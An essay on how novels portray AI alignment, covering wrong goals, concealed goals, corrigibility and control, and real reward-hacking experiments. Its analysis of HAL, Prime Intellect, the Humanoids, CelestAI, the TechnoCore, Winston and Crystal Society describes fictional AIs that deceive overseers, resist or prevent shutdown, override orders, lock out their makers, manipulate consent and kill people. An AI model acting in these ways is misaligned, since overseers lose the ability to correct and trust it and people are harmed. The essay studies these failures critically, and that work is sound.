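# How novels about artificial intelligence portray the alignment problem and the choice between control and partnership

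## The alignment problem and the novels that took it up

The alignment problem is how to make an artificial intelligence (AI) system pursue what its makers or users want. In *Inhuman Intelligence*, a review that covers Benjamín Labatut's novel *The MANIAC*, Ecker (2025) dates the phrase's entry into public discussion to the AI boom of "a couple of years ago" and counts it among the buzzwords. The worry is much older, and for much of its history it was found mainly in fiction. Since the 1940s, and more loosely since 1818, novelists have written about artificial minds that pursue the wrong goals, hide their aims, or outgrow their makers.

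### Two ways to go wrong

Gabriel Recchia, who wrote the last chapter of *AI Narratives*, a scholarly history of stories about intelligent machines, gives the example of a kitchen robot whose owner wants it to toss pancakes. The owner gives it a point for every second the pancake stays off the floor. After some practice, the robot hurls the pancake as high and as far as it can. It is not malfunctioning or rebelling. It does this because the score rewards time in the air but not catching the pancake. Henrickson (2020) reports in her review of the book that Recchia contrasted this example with screen stories in which circuits go haywire and robots rebel, and thought it a shame that the screen shows so little of the real problem.

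This is called value misalignment: a system's goal differs from what people want, often because the stated goal left something out. With pancakes the harm is small, because the owner sees the mess and changes the score. But suppose the robot also learns that owners switch off robots that throw food at the ceiling. If its goal is still long throws, its best strategy is to toss pancakes gently while anyone is in the kitchen and wait until no one is there. It now has a concealed goal, an aim that a system hides while it behaves as people expect. The owner is in a much worse position than before, because the robot passes every test, just as it would if its goal really were to catch the pancake.

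The two faults can occur together, since a hidden goal is usually also a wrong one, but they lead to different kinds of novel. A wrong goal creates irony because the machine is doing what the characters asked it to do. When the goal is hidden, the story is suspenseful because the characters, and often the reader, can't tell whether the machine is loyal or waiting for a chance to act against them.

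A pancake robot is weaker than its owner, but most of the novels are about a machine that is stronger, or soon will be. The extreme case is superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. Controlling such a machine means keeping the power to restrict, correct or switch it off, whatever it wants. Corrigibility is instead a property of the machine itself. A corrigible system lets people correct it or shut it down. If a lock fails, a machine that wants to escape will leave, but a corrigible one will let its owner repair the lock.

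Corrigibility is hard to achieve because nearly any other goal conflicts with it. A robot whose goal is to make pancakes has a reason to stay on, because it can't make them when it is off. Max Harms, a novelist and alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, therefore proposes giving an AI corrigibility as its only goal. He discussed the proposal with the podcast host Wilbin in October 2025. Harms says essentially nobody has tried it in practice yet.

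In a partnership, humans and AI cooperate through trust, bargaining or mutual rights, and neither simply commands the other. In a guardianship, a machine rules people and is meant to act for their good. A partnership can easily become a guardianship without anyone noticing, because an AI adviser whose advice nobody turns down has more or less started to govern.

### From creature to optimiser

Mechanical servants are older than the novel. In their chapter on Homer in *AI Narratives*, Genevieve Liveley and Sam Thomas find them in the self-sailing ships of the *Odyssey* and the artificial attendants of the *Iliad*. In a passage that Henrickson quotes, they rank these servants above an oar and below a human being.

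*Science Fiction Tried to Warn Us about AI. Or Did It?* (World Literature Today, 2023) argues that Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) has always been literally about artificial intelligence, because the creature learns all he knows from humankind. That stretches the term, but one episode is relevant to the alignment problem. The creature, whom his maker Victor has abandoned, asks Victor to build him a companion and promises that the two of them will go to South America and trouble nobody. Victor agrees and starts work, but then tears the half-finished body apart, partly because she too would think for herself and might refuse to honour a bargain made before she existed. The creature thus offers a partnership, and Victor refuses to finish the companion for at least one reason that does not depend on anyone's malice.

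A century later, Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, forced labour. Its robots are artificial people whom a company mass-produces for factory work, and they rise up and exterminate humanity. Kanta Dihal, another contributor to *AI Narratives*, argues that such uprisings reflect much older accounts of intelligent people whom others used as tools, and are not really about technology. That seems right for *R.U.R.*, and it matters because a slave revolt and a badly scored robot call for opposite remedies. Slaves need their freedom, but freeing the pancake robot would only let it pursue its faulty score further.

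Isaac Asimov, who began publishing his robot stories in the 1940s, kept the robot servants of earlier fiction but dropped their revolt. His robots obey three built-in laws, and the trouble comes from what the laws fail to settle. He called the fear of mechanical men the Frankenstein complex.

In the 1960s, the Cold War led novelists to imagine computers in control of weapons. The computer in D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) is a strategist that takes charge of America's nuclear weapons, plans against its makers and has the means to carry out its plans. University of Michigan's *Science Fiction Filmsite* compares the film of *Colossus* with the earlier film *Gog*, in which the computer turns on people because Russian agents have altered its program. Colossus turns on its makers without any sabotage, which brings the Cold War thriller very close to the alignment problem. David Gerrold,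 who published a computer novel in 1972, later complained in SD Times that the people who built Skynet, the military computer of the *Terminator* films, had learned nothing from *Colossus*. Some computer strategists of the decade were friendlier. Mike, whom the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction counts among its self-aware computers, helps his human friends plan a revolution on the Moon in Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966).

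In cyberpunk, the science fiction of networks and corporations that flourished in the 1980s, AIs still make plans but no longer have an arsenal. In William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), the law limits what an AI may become, and an AI called Wintermute recruits a crew of criminals to get around it. In the sequel, *Count Zero* (1986), the freed AIs appear in cyberspace as voodoo gods.

Much of the next stage took place online. Roger Williams wrote his novella *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* in 1994 and put it on the web in 2002. Its godlike computer has ended hunger, poverty and death, and the heroine, as Mental Floss recounts, spends her time getting as close to dying as the computer will let her. In Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005), which he also released as a free download, the planets of the solar system are used to build one enormous computer while the human characters flee.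 The machines in stories like these are optimisers. They maximise one thing, human safety in Williams's book and computing power in Stross's, and people suffer from whatever that leaves out. The Singularity Institute, as MIRI then called itself, described a similar danger in a statement of its views. It said that robots that resent their low status belong in science fiction, and that the more plausible danger is that people need scarce resources to live and machines may have other uses for those resources. This was a little unfair to science fiction, since *Accelerando* portrays that second danger.

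Novels from 2025 and 2026 portray AI either as something like today's chatbots or as the superintelligent computer of older fiction. The reviewer at GeekDad, in *Stack Overflow* (2026), saw more fiction in which AI, like today's chatbots, produces sentences, turns up everywhere, and may or may not be intelligent. In Ada Hoffmann's *Ignore All Previous Instructions*, the danger is a company that owns the rights to every story on Callisto, a moon of Jupiter, and uses a quite mindless AI to produce the approved ones. One columnist's review copies are thin evidence of a trend, though, and Liu (2026), in *Stack Overflow*, still found superintelligent computers alongside the chatbots in another batch that November.

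Two recent thrillers by people who know the technology feature the older, more powerful kind of machine. Harms's *Red Heart* (2025) is set inside a secret Chinese project, where the hero is a spy whose official job is to make sure that an AI named Yunna has the right values. *A review of Red Heart, the new AI alignment novel* (2025), by a friend of Harms's, credits him with avoiding the two obvious endings, utopia and everybody dead. *Carbon Zero* (2026), by the computer scientist Craig Stanfill, is about an AI agent called Xerxes that spreads through the world's servers and commandeers other agents. According to Townhall's *What’s the Worst AI Could Do?* (2026), an admiring opinion column, Xerxes remains under the control of its creator, a technology boss with no redeeming qualities, yet the results are dreadful. The blogger Bayesian Investor raises a similar worry in *Red Heart* (2025),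 a review of Harms's novel, asking whom a corrigible AI of superhuman ability should obey if somebody does build one.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The classic argument for why such a machine might end up beyond human control comes from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on German codes at Bletchley Park. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that could far outdo even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under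 control".

By definition, the machine surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. But the definition doesn't establish how much better each new design would be than the one before. If the gains shrink at every step, there is improvement but no explosion, so "unquestionably" was too strong.

Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, complains that people who quote the passage nearly always leave out the proviso about docility. He reads it as an admission that Good did not believe humans would know how to control the machine, so the machine would have to tell them. But such advice is useful only if the machine is already aligned with human interests, because a machine with a concealed goal would give bad instructions.

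In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that the intelligence explosion might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it, and that the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings. He was relying on the machines' goal, whereas his 1965 paper relies on their docility, as does Harms's proposal sixty years later.

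Right after the proviso, Good remarked that "it is curious that this point is made so seldom outside of science fiction," and added that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously. He then mentioned a story in which a machine refuses, for its own reasons, to design a better one. That is an alignment problem between one machine and the next, and Victor Frankenstein faced a similar problem with the companion his creature asked him to make. Good was not worried about successors. He wrote that the ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, and that he was in no position to guess on what principles.

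In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge accepted Good's intelligence explosion but did not accept that the machine would be docile. He argued that it would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He thought science fiction writers had perhaps been the first to feel the force of this. Good's own paper opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on building the machine early, but his assistant Leslie Pendleton told Barrat that he later changed his mind about the intelligence explosion, and by the late 1990s he suspected that "survival" ought to read "extinction".

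### Four answers

In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell asks how people, if they are going to make entities far more powerful than themselves, can ensure that those entities never have power over them. According to *World Literature Today*, science fiction writers have asked this question from the start. The novels offer four answers, which rely on the question's assumptions to different degrees.

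Trying to control the machine means accepting Russell's question as he posed it. Asimov's laws and the corrigible AI in *Red Heart* are both attempts at control. One difficulty is that the less capable party has to design the controls. Another, raised in *Carbon Zero*, is the person who has charge of them.

Working with the machine means giving up absolute guarantees. Each side has some power over the other, and each needs a reason to keep faith, as Mike and his human friends do in *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*. Perhaps because stories depend on conflict, *World Literature Today* has difficulty finding AIs that cooperate with humans, and its example is the film *Interstellar*. But its list of rebellious machines after *R.U.R.* includes only films, and novels may well contain more cooperative AIs.

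Other novels let the machine rule and drop the objection to its having power. Prime Intellect's rule is an unhappy one, but in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, vastly capable AIs called Minds run an entire civilisation, mostly to its citizens' satisfaction. The Irish Times' *Sci-fi/fantasy reads* (2025) still called it an unexpected premise that AI is the planet's saviour in Lucy Lapinska's *Some Body Like Me* (2025).

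Russell's question doesn't arise if people decline to build intelligent machines. In Frank Herbert's *Dune*, humans fought a war against thinking machines ten thousand years before the story begins, and have trained their minds to do without them ever since. The novel came out in 1965, the same year Good published a paper saying that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine soon.

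## How novels show a machine pursuing the wrong goal

The pancake robot goes wrong because its owner scored the wrong thing, but a robot can also go wrong when two sensible instructions conflict. The classic case is Asimov's *Runaround* (1942), the short story that first set out the Three Laws of Robotics. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the other two.

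### A robot that runs in circles

Two engineers, Powell and Donovan, have come to Mercury to reopen a mining station. They need selenium to repair the equipment that protects them from the sun's heat, so Donovan sends their robot, Speedy, to fetch some from a pool seventeen miles away. Five hours later Speedy has not returned. Donovan plots its radio signal on a map and finds that Speedy has circled the pool four times in two hours. When the two men get close enough to call to it, it recites Gilbert and Sullivan and runs off.

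Powell eventually works out what has happened. In a robot's brain the laws act as "potentials", pushes and pulls of varying strength. Donovan gave his order casually, so the pull of the Second Law is weak. Speedy cost as much as a battleship, so its manufacturer made the Third Law unusually strong. Volcanic gas near the pool eats away iron, so the danger increases as Speedy gets closer.

A small calculation shows why Speedy runs in a circle. Asimov gives no figures, so these numbers are only illustrative. Suppose the order pulls Speedy towards the pool with a constant strength of 10, and the danger pushes it away with a strength of 40/r, where r is its distance from the pool in miles. At 8 miles the push is only 5, so Speedy moves closer. At 2 miles the push is 20, so it retreats. The two forces balance at 4 miles, and Speedy returns to that distance whenever it strays. Neither force changes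 as Speedy moves around the four-mile circle, so it can run round it for ever.

Donovan suggests increasing the danger, so he and Powell have two older robots throw jars of oxalic acid, which gives off carbon monoxide in the heat. In the calculation, this might raise the push to 60/r and move the balance point out to 6 miles. But the gas drifts away, the push drops back to 40/r, and Speedy returns to its old circle. A stronger order would have worked better, since a pull of 40 would bring Speedy within a mile of the pool. But the deadlock has already disrupted its brain, and it ignores orders.

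Donovan told Speedy to fetch some selenium but didn't mention that two people would die without it. If he had, the First Law would have applied from the start. Powell eventually shows Speedy that a life is at stake by walking out into the sunlight until he can no longer get back on his own. Speedy hesitates, then recovers and carries him to the shade.

In *Runaround*, another robot nearly reaches Powell first. It is an older model, built so that it couldn't move without a human rider because its makers wanted to reassure the public. It comes for him without a rider, and when he orders it to stop, it keeps coming because he is in danger. This is a brief nuisance in *Runaround*, but in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands", published five years later, machines that disobey people in order to protect them take over the world.

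### Guarding men from harm

Williamson's machines are small black robots called humanoids. In the story, published in Astounding in 1947, they open a shop in a small town under a sign that reads "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm." This is also their built-in goal, the Prime Directive. It doesn't specify how much risk people may still take, or what people should have left to do once machines do everything.

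At first the humanoids do good work for free. They replace police officers and bank tellers, and they put Underhill, who sells simpler machines, out of business. The gap in their directive becomes clear once they hold enough of these jobs to enforce it. They forbid any activity that might be dangerous, and they make people who resist happy by operating on their brains. In *The Humanoids* (1949), the novel Williamson developed from the story, they also ban tobacco and stop a physicist's research. When his wife complains of boredom, they give her a drug that wipes her mind and leaves her content.

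The humanoids don't do exactly what they were told, because their directive includes "obey" and they refuse orders to leave people alone. The directive doesn't rank its parts, but the humanoids put guarding people above obeying them, as Asimov's laws do. One of Asimov's robots would therefore behave much like a humanoid if it counted cigarettes and boredom as harm, and the machines in his story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) go some way in that direction.

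The humanoids' inventor, Sledge, can't repair them because he made sure that nobody could. One of his earlier discoveries had led to a war that destroyed his planet, so he wanted machines that no general or politician could misuse. He tries to destroy their central brain with a beam but fails, and they operate on him. Afterwards he remembers nothing of his former life and says he is happy.

In a 1991 interview, Williamson traced the feeling of the story to his early childhood on a remote Mexican ranch. His mother was frightened of the place and kept him in his crib for too long, and he felt trapped by people he couldn't hate because he loved them. He also said he meant the end of the novel, in which the brainwashed hero no longer sees any reason to resist, as a tragedy. No two of some fifty newspaper reviewers read it the same way. Stories of this kind are hard to interpret because if the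 machine can make people content with whatever it has done to them, their contentment is no evidence that it had the right goal.

### A computer that cannot let anyone die

The Three Laws appear again, by name, in Williams's *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*. Lawrence, the programmer, builds them into a series of talking computers. He refuses to release the source code because he doesn't want the army to use the computers to guide missiles. Like Sledge, he protects his work against misuse by making it hard to change.

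Lawrence gets an early warning after a man fires a rifle in the studio during one of his television appearances. Prime Intellect refuses to take part in any more live appearances with him, and when he threatens to make it an order, it replies that it cannot comply. Lawrence is annoyed but also delighted that the First Law works. He thinks of deleting the association between live television and snipers, but he is too proud of the machine to do it.

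Soon afterwards, Prime Intellect discovers how to move matter at a distance and goes exploring. In a hospital near the laboratory, a nurse has just given a huge dose of morphine to Caroline Hubert, who is 106 and riddled with tumours. Her chart records a tolerance she doesn't have, because her regular nurse has been stealing the drug for years. The computer has never met anybody with anything worse than a cold. It gets her heart beating, removes the morphine molecule by molecule, and takes out the tumours. She is still frail and it doesn't know why, so it builds itself more hardware and reads a medical encyclopaedia. It learns that Caroline is frail because she is old, and that the same will happen to everyone on Earth unless something prevents it.

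Meanwhile, Lawrence is at his console trying to add what he left out. He tells the system to treat altering a person without permission as a serious harm, and it accepts this rule and another against reading people's minds. Then he tries to forbid using any technology on a person's surroundings without permission. The system rejects this because it conflicts with something the First Law already requires, and Lawrence realises that there is a hospital down the road. The rules it accepted can't protect Caroline from being rescued either, because he can't make any other harm count as much as death.

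Later in the novel, Lawrence explains the arithmetic. For each law, the computer divides the impact of acting by the impact of not acting, and it must act when the result is below one. If changing Caroline's body without asking counts as 2 and letting her die counts as 100 (again, illustrative figures), the result is 0.02, so the computer must go ahead. Lawrence is more worried about results close to one. In those cases, acting could push the result back above one, and the computer would have to keep stopping and starting forever, a software version of Speedy's problem.

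Lawrence had defined "human" to exclude animals and aliens. Prime Intellect does something far worse than keeping Caroline alive when it finds hundreds of inhabited worlds and shuts them all down because their people might some day threaten humanity. Lawrence had tried to talk it out of this and failed. By then he could read its rules but not change them, since it had locked him out while it was treating Caroline. He tells her that he would have smashed the machine if he had suspected what it would become. That isn't quite honest. On the day itself, he thought of tripping the circuit breakers in the basement, understood what might follow if he didn't, and left them alone because he loved what he had made.

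In *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, a commentary he published alongside the novel, Williams blames Lawrence for this and says his real failure was building a machine that prevents him from fixing what is wrong. Williams also finds a flaw in the laws themselves. They govern how the computer responds from moment to moment to what people want, but they give it no larger purpose or ethical system by which to judge the results. That explains why Lawrence's patches don't help much. Each one adds another thing to avoid, but the computer treats it as less bad than death.

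The novelist Deni Ellis Béchard thinks this sort of failure is more likely than the more famous one, in which a machine cares nothing for people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that is assigned to make paperclips and turns the whole universe into them. In *What If Instead of Making Paperclips We Asked an AI Super-Intelligence*, Béchard writes that reading about this made him wonder what a machine would do if it rigidly put protecting people first. In his novel *We Are Dreams in the Eternal Machine*, everyone on Earth wakes up alone in a room. The AI has separated people forever because they are the greatest danger to one another. It has given each of them a private world that suits their desires, and a friend who heard Béchard describe this arrangement asked where to sign up.

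### Permission and profit

Lawrence's patches were about permission, and the problem may have been only that he added them too late. In *Friendship Is Optimal* (2012), a work of *My Little Pony* fan fiction by a writer who calls himself Iceman, the machine has a rule of this kind from the start. CelestAI runs an online game set in the ponies' country, Equestria, and its goal is to satisfy human values through friendship and ponies. The goal leaves out every other way people might want their values satisfied.

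This would hardly matter in an ordinary game, but it matters once CelestAI learns to copy human minds into its computers. There it can satisfy people's values far more thoroughly than it could on Earth, provided that they live as ponies. It is not allowed to upload anyone who hasn't agreed, but it is allowed to persuade, and it knows each player very well. It offers each person what they lack. As more people leave, the world becomes emptier and poorer for those who stay, and almost everyone eventually agrees to be uploaded.

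The rule prevents CelestAI from taking people by force, but it doesn't ensure that they could just as well have refused, as permission normally should. Nobody repairs the goal, because its programmer moves to Equestria too, and soon hardly anyone is left outside with the power or the wish to interfere. The machine then expands into space for more material for its computers. It finds planets that send out radio signals, checks them for humans, finds none, and uses them up. Iceman's definition of a human thus has much the same result as Lawrence's.

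In Robert Harris's thriller *The Fear Index* (2011), Alexander Hoffmann, a physicist who runs a hedge fund in Geneva, has built a trading program called VIXAL-4. Its goal is to make a profit, which it does by detecting fear in the news and betting on how frightened investors will behave. Profit is a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for how well the program predicts panic. It is a fair measure as long as the program can only watch the markets. But a program that can also act in the world may earn more by causing a panic that it has already bet on, and the goal of making a profit does not rule this out.

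In the novel, the gap appears when VIXAL-4 drops the hedges that limit the fund's risk and makes enormous bets that the market will fall. Meanwhile, someone has been using Hoffmann's name and money to arrange events that terrify him, and he comes to believe it is the program. The climax comes on 6 May 2010, the day of the real "flash crash", when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. The fund is slow to interfere because the program is making so much money. By the time Hoffmann sets fire to the program's computers, it is also running somewhere else.

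These stories involve three kinds of failure, which call for different repairs. Where rules conflict, as in *Runaround*, a designer can change their strengths or their order. That wouldn't help with the humanoids or Prime Intellect, which follow a clear top priority too literally. They would need a goal that included more of what people care about, or an owner who could still say no. A proxy such as profit is the hardest problem to catch in advance, because it can give good results for years and stop serving its purpose only when the machine becomes strong enough to influence what is being measured.

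Speedy's trouble is a malfunction, and *Runaround* is the funniest of the stories. The others are more disturbing because the machines do harm while working properly. When a machine breaks down, the characters can hope to restore it to the way it was supposed to run. Prime Intellect shuts down the alien worlds while the First Law is working just as Lawrence built it, and every improvement in its hardware has made it better at enforcing that law. It does seem to break down when Lawrence and Caroline overload it, but that happens long afterward, at the end of the novel. HAL, the murderous computer of *2001*, kills because of what he has to hide, though readers often assume he has simply gone mad.

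### Written goals and trained ones

A machine clever enough to cure old age probably does know that Lawrence doesn't want it to wipe out the aliens, since he has told it so. But it can know what he wants without having that as its goal, and making it cleverer is only sure to improve its knowledge. The objection that such a clever machine would understand what people want is stronger against stories in which the machine misunderstands words. Today's language models are rather good at telling what people mean, and few of them would interpret "guard men from harm" as an instruction to perform brain surgery.

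A more serious weakness of these stories is that, in most of them, the machine's goal is a sentence somebody wrote. Developers do not write goals into current AI systems this way. They first train a neural network to predict an enormous amount of text, then train it further by rewarding the answers and actions they prefer. Each round of training slightly adjusts billions of numbers in the network. Some companies write down the principles they want a model to follow, but the document influences the model through training, which does not guarantee that the model will adopt the principles as written.

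Some of what the stories portray still applies despite this difference, because a reward can leave things out just as a sentence can. In 2016, OpenAI described a program that its researchers had trained to play a boat-racing game, using the game's score as the reward. Players scored by hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, but it scored about 20 per cent more than human players. Its behaviour is almost exactly like the pancake robot's. The researchers could see the boat circling and choose a different reward, whereas Lawrence found out what was wrong when the machine was already more powerful than he was. Williams says in his commentary that the consequences of a mistake grow with the power of the technology.

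But the stories can give the impression that alignment is mainly a matter of careful drafting. Readers of "With Folded Hands" can see what the Prime Directive is missing and think of a better one. With a trained system, even a perfect reward may not be enough. In an experiment published in 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the program ran past it to the right-hand end. The reward was correct, but the program had learned to go right, which had always worked just as well.

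The computer in *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* is more like a current AI system than its Three Laws suggest. Most of its mind is a vast table of associations that it writes as it learns. To find out what an entry means, Lawrence has to pick one and ask the computer, which Williams compares to a neurosurgeon stimulating a single nerve cell and asking the patient what comes to mind. Even the words of the laws get their meaning from this table, and the meanings aren't always the ones Lawrence intended. Unlike a current system, Prime Intellect has a separate component that checks every action against the First Law and never lets a violation through. Nobody knows how to build such a reliable check into a trained network.

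In his commentary, Williams moved further away from written goals. He had come to think that the behaviour of real AI would emerge as a fairly simple system learned, and that early systems almost certainly wouldn't have carefully thought-out ethics, because their makers would be busy getting them to work at all. He was reassured that people would probably have simple systems to practise on before they had to deal with dangerous ones. But practice helps only if the faults show, and Langosco's program behaved just like one pursuing the coin as long as the coin stayed at the right-hand end.

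## How novels show a machine hiding its goals

Unlike Langosco's program, which wasn't hiding anything, a machine with a concealed goal has worked out what its owners want to see and shows them that. This makes it hard to catch and hard to write about. Suppose a novelist describes a ship's computer entirely from the crew's point of view. A loyal computer would answer their questions politely and keep the air clean, and so would a disloyal one that was good at hiding it. The two novels would be identical until the disloyal computer openly acted against the crew. If it never needed to, readers would finish the book without learning that it was about deception.

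The novelist has to give the reader some knowledge that the characters lack for most or all of the book. The characters may find out once the damage is done, which makes the earlier scenes look different. The machine may tell the story itself and admit to the reader what it hides from everyone else. Or the novelist may show the reader the same memos and test results that the characters have, and leave some doubt about what they mean. Arthur C. Clarke tried something close to each of these methods with one computer, HAL 9000, in two novels.

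### The computer that had to keep a secret

HAL runs the spaceship *Discovery* in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), which Clarke wrote while working on the film with Stanley Kubrick. Two astronauts, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, look after the ship while three scientists hibernate. The voyage's real purpose is to follow a radio signal from an alien slab found buried on the Moon. HAL and the scientists know this, but Bowman and Poole don't, and HAL has orders not to tell them. According to *Need to Know*, Shmoop's guide to one of the chapters, the planners feared that the two men's manner would give the secret away when they talked to Earth.

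Those orders conflict with HAL's purpose of processing information accurately without distorting or hiding it. Asimov's Speedy also had conflicting instructions, but he ran in circles where anyone could see him. HAL goes on running the ship, and one small sign of trouble is the short electronic noise he makes, as if clearing his throat, before he announces something nobody has asked about. In a passage that LitCharts' *2001* quotes, Clarke writes that HAL picked up this habit in the last few weeks.

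HAL also reports a fault in the AE-35, a unit that keeps the ship's antenna pointed at Earth. The astronauts replace it, but they find nothing wrong with the old one when they test it. According to LitCharts, Mission Control agrees and hints that they may need to disconnect HAL for a while. Bowman and Poole discuss this tactfully because they know he is listening. HAL then kills Poole outside the ship, and later the three sleeping crew members, but Bowman survives and disconnects him.

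Readers know about the slab from earlier chapters, but Clarke explains what keeping it secret has done to HAL only after Poole's death, in a short chapter set inside HAL's mind. The philosopher Daniel Dennett quotes from this chapter in *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (2020), an essay first published in the 1990s. The conflict between truth and "concealment of truth" is slowly destroying HAL's integrity, and he has begun to make mistakes that he would deny making. LitCharts suggests he might have endured this if nobody had threatened to disconnect him. But he can't imagine being unconscious, so he decides to get rid of the crew and complete the mission alone.

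HAL hides the purpose of the voyage because people ordered him to, and he hides his plan to kill the crew because they would switch him off if they knew. His false report about the antenna gives him away. Dennett thinks this mistake is the weakest point in the story, because the characters believe that a computer of HAL's type can't make mistakes. A machine that deals with hard problems by taking shortcuts must sometimes be wrong. If so, the false report is poor evidence of a troubled mind, since a loyal HAL would also have made a mistake eventually.

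Dennett is more impressed by HAL's declaration, in the film, that he still has the greatest enthusiasm for the mission. It could be sincere or a desperate ploy. Dennett argues that a machine that can mean what it says can also speak insincerely.

Clarke explained the false report differently in the sequel, *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982). In a secret memo to Washington, an official named Heywood Floyd writes that HAL invented the fault to break the radio link with the people on Earth who were monitoring him. Floyd calls this a direct lie, although deliberate error was "unthinkable" to HAL in the earlier novel.

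Floyd isn't a very good witness, though. He admits that he is no computer specialist, that he may have misunderstood Chandra, and that he can only guess why HAL turned on the crew. He complains that Chandra gets defensive whenever anyone discusses HAL. HAL can't help, because Chandra has erased his memory from the moment the trouble started. When Chandra asks him about the AE-35, he remembers no failure and asks where Bowman and Poole are. Floyd passes on Chandra's diagnosis, a "Hofstadter-Moebius loop". *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (Hryszko, 2026) has since applied the idea to language models.

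Chandra has no doubt that HAL is now safe, but Floyd carries a hidden radio cut-off that could kill HAL in a second, and he hasn't told Chandra about it. The people keeping this secret blame the deaths on an earlier secret, kept on the same ship. At the end of the memo, Floyd writes that HAL is on probation and wonders whether HAL knows. If he does, his good behaviour is much weaker evidence that he is safe, since he would have a reason to behave well whatever he wanted.

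### Helpers with plans of their own

Lying makes HAL ill but doesn't trouble the TechnoCore, the society of AIs in Dan Simmons's *Hyperion* (1989) and *The Fall of Hyperion* (1990). The AIs broke away from human control centuries before the story begins, but the Hegemony, the government of most human worlds, still can't function without them. They advise it and provide its farcasters, doorways through which people step from one planet to another.

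The AIs in the Core disagree about what to do with humanity. The Stables want to go on living alongside people, the Volatiles want to get rid of them, and the Ultimates care only about building a godlike Ultimate Intelligence, even if they must give up their own existence for it. Because the Core has no single goal, an AI from a friendly faction could tell the truth about its own intentions and still give a false impression of the others'.

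The Core's biggest secret is that its AIs live in the network connecting the farcaster doorways and use the brains of people passing through as computing power. They hide this because the Hegemony would otherwise turn the doorways off. They also stage an invasion, blame it on a society of human exiles called the Ousters, and offer the Hegemony a weapon against it that would kill enormous numbers of people.

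The humans learn this largely from AIs themselves rather than by watching the Core carefully. The Core created a copy of the poet John Keats, an AI with a human body, who hires a detective to find out who murdered him. Her investigation uncovers the Core's factions. Later, an AI named Ummon explains the Core's plans in riddling conversations, and a second Keats tells the head of the government, Meina Gladstone, where the Core is hiding. Gladstone has the farcasters destroyed, which cuts the worlds off from one another.

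It is believable that a divided group would leak, since a faction that is losing an argument may gain by telling outsiders about it. That motive is also a reason to distrust what the faction tells them. Simmons returned to this problem in two later novels, *Endymion* (1996) and *The Rise of Endymion* (1997). In them, one of the characters has turned the events of the first two books into a famous poem, which turns out to be wrong about some of what the Core did. The account in the earlier books is therefore not fully reliable.

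In Dan Brown's *Origin* (2017), the machine is a helpful companion for nearly the whole book. A gunman shoots Edmond Kirsch, a billionaire computer scientist, in front of an audience just before he can announce a discovery about the origin and future of humanity. Kirsch's AI assistant, Winston, then guides the hero, Robert Langdon, through Spain to find the password that will release the recorded announcement. Winston is witty and tireless, and he really wants Langdon to succeed.

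At the end, Langdon learns that Winston arranged Kirsch's murder. Kirsch had asked Winston to help the announcement reach as many people as possible, and a public assassination brought it an enormous audience. Kirsch hadn't said that he wanted to be alive for it, and would hardly have thought to. He was already dying of cancer, and Winston argues that he would have approved, though Kirsch can no longer confirm this.

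Winston had posed as the religious "Regent" who gave the gunman his orders, and as an anonymous informant who fed the story to the press. He hid this because people would have stopped him. Langdon could not have detected it from the way Winston treated him, since a loyal assistant would also have helped him find the password. He gets suspicious because the informant's address combines the Spanish words for "hill" and "church", and Kirsch had named Winston after Churchill. It is hard to see why an AI capable of coordinating such a complex murder plot would use an address that hinted at its own name. Winston's confession is more believable, because by then the world has seen the announcement and he is about to delete himself, so the truth can no longer interfere with his plan.

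### A narrator who wants to be adored

Unlike Langdon, who sees only what Winston shows him, readers of *Crystal Society* (2016) get the story from the machine's side. It is the first novel by Max Harms, who later wrote *Red Heart*. The narrator is an AI called Face, who wants to understand all humans and win their adoration. She is one of many siblings controlling a robot named Socrates, according to the publisher's description reproduced in shurain's *Review of 'Crystal Society' on 'Goodreads'*. A reader on Goodreads compared the first half to *Inside Out*, the animated film about the emotions in a girl's head, with an AI in place of the girl.

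Each sibling has its own goal. Wiki wants knowledge, Safety wants to survive, and Growth wants power. They use a currency called strength to bargain over what the robot will do, and a sibling can spend more on a decision it cares a lot about. The scientists who study Socrates hear the result as the words of one rather likeable robot.

Suppose a scientist asks Socrates whether it would like to leave the laboratory, though the book has no such scene. Face would want to give whatever answer made him fond of the robot, and Safety would want the answer least likely to get Socrates switched off. If they agreed on "I'm very happy here with you," the scientist would hear a warm, simple reply that revealed neither sibling's goal. He could question the robot for hours without learning that Safety existed.

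The siblings hide their escape plans from the scientists because the scientists have power over them. Face's goal gives her another reason for secrecy. People don't usually adore someone they know is calculating how to be adored, so she has to appear to want something else. Unlike HAL's deception, hers doesn't result from something going wrong, and she feels no guilt about it. According to the blurb for the sequel, *Crystal Mentality*, Face also has to out-think her siblings as they fight for control of the body they share.

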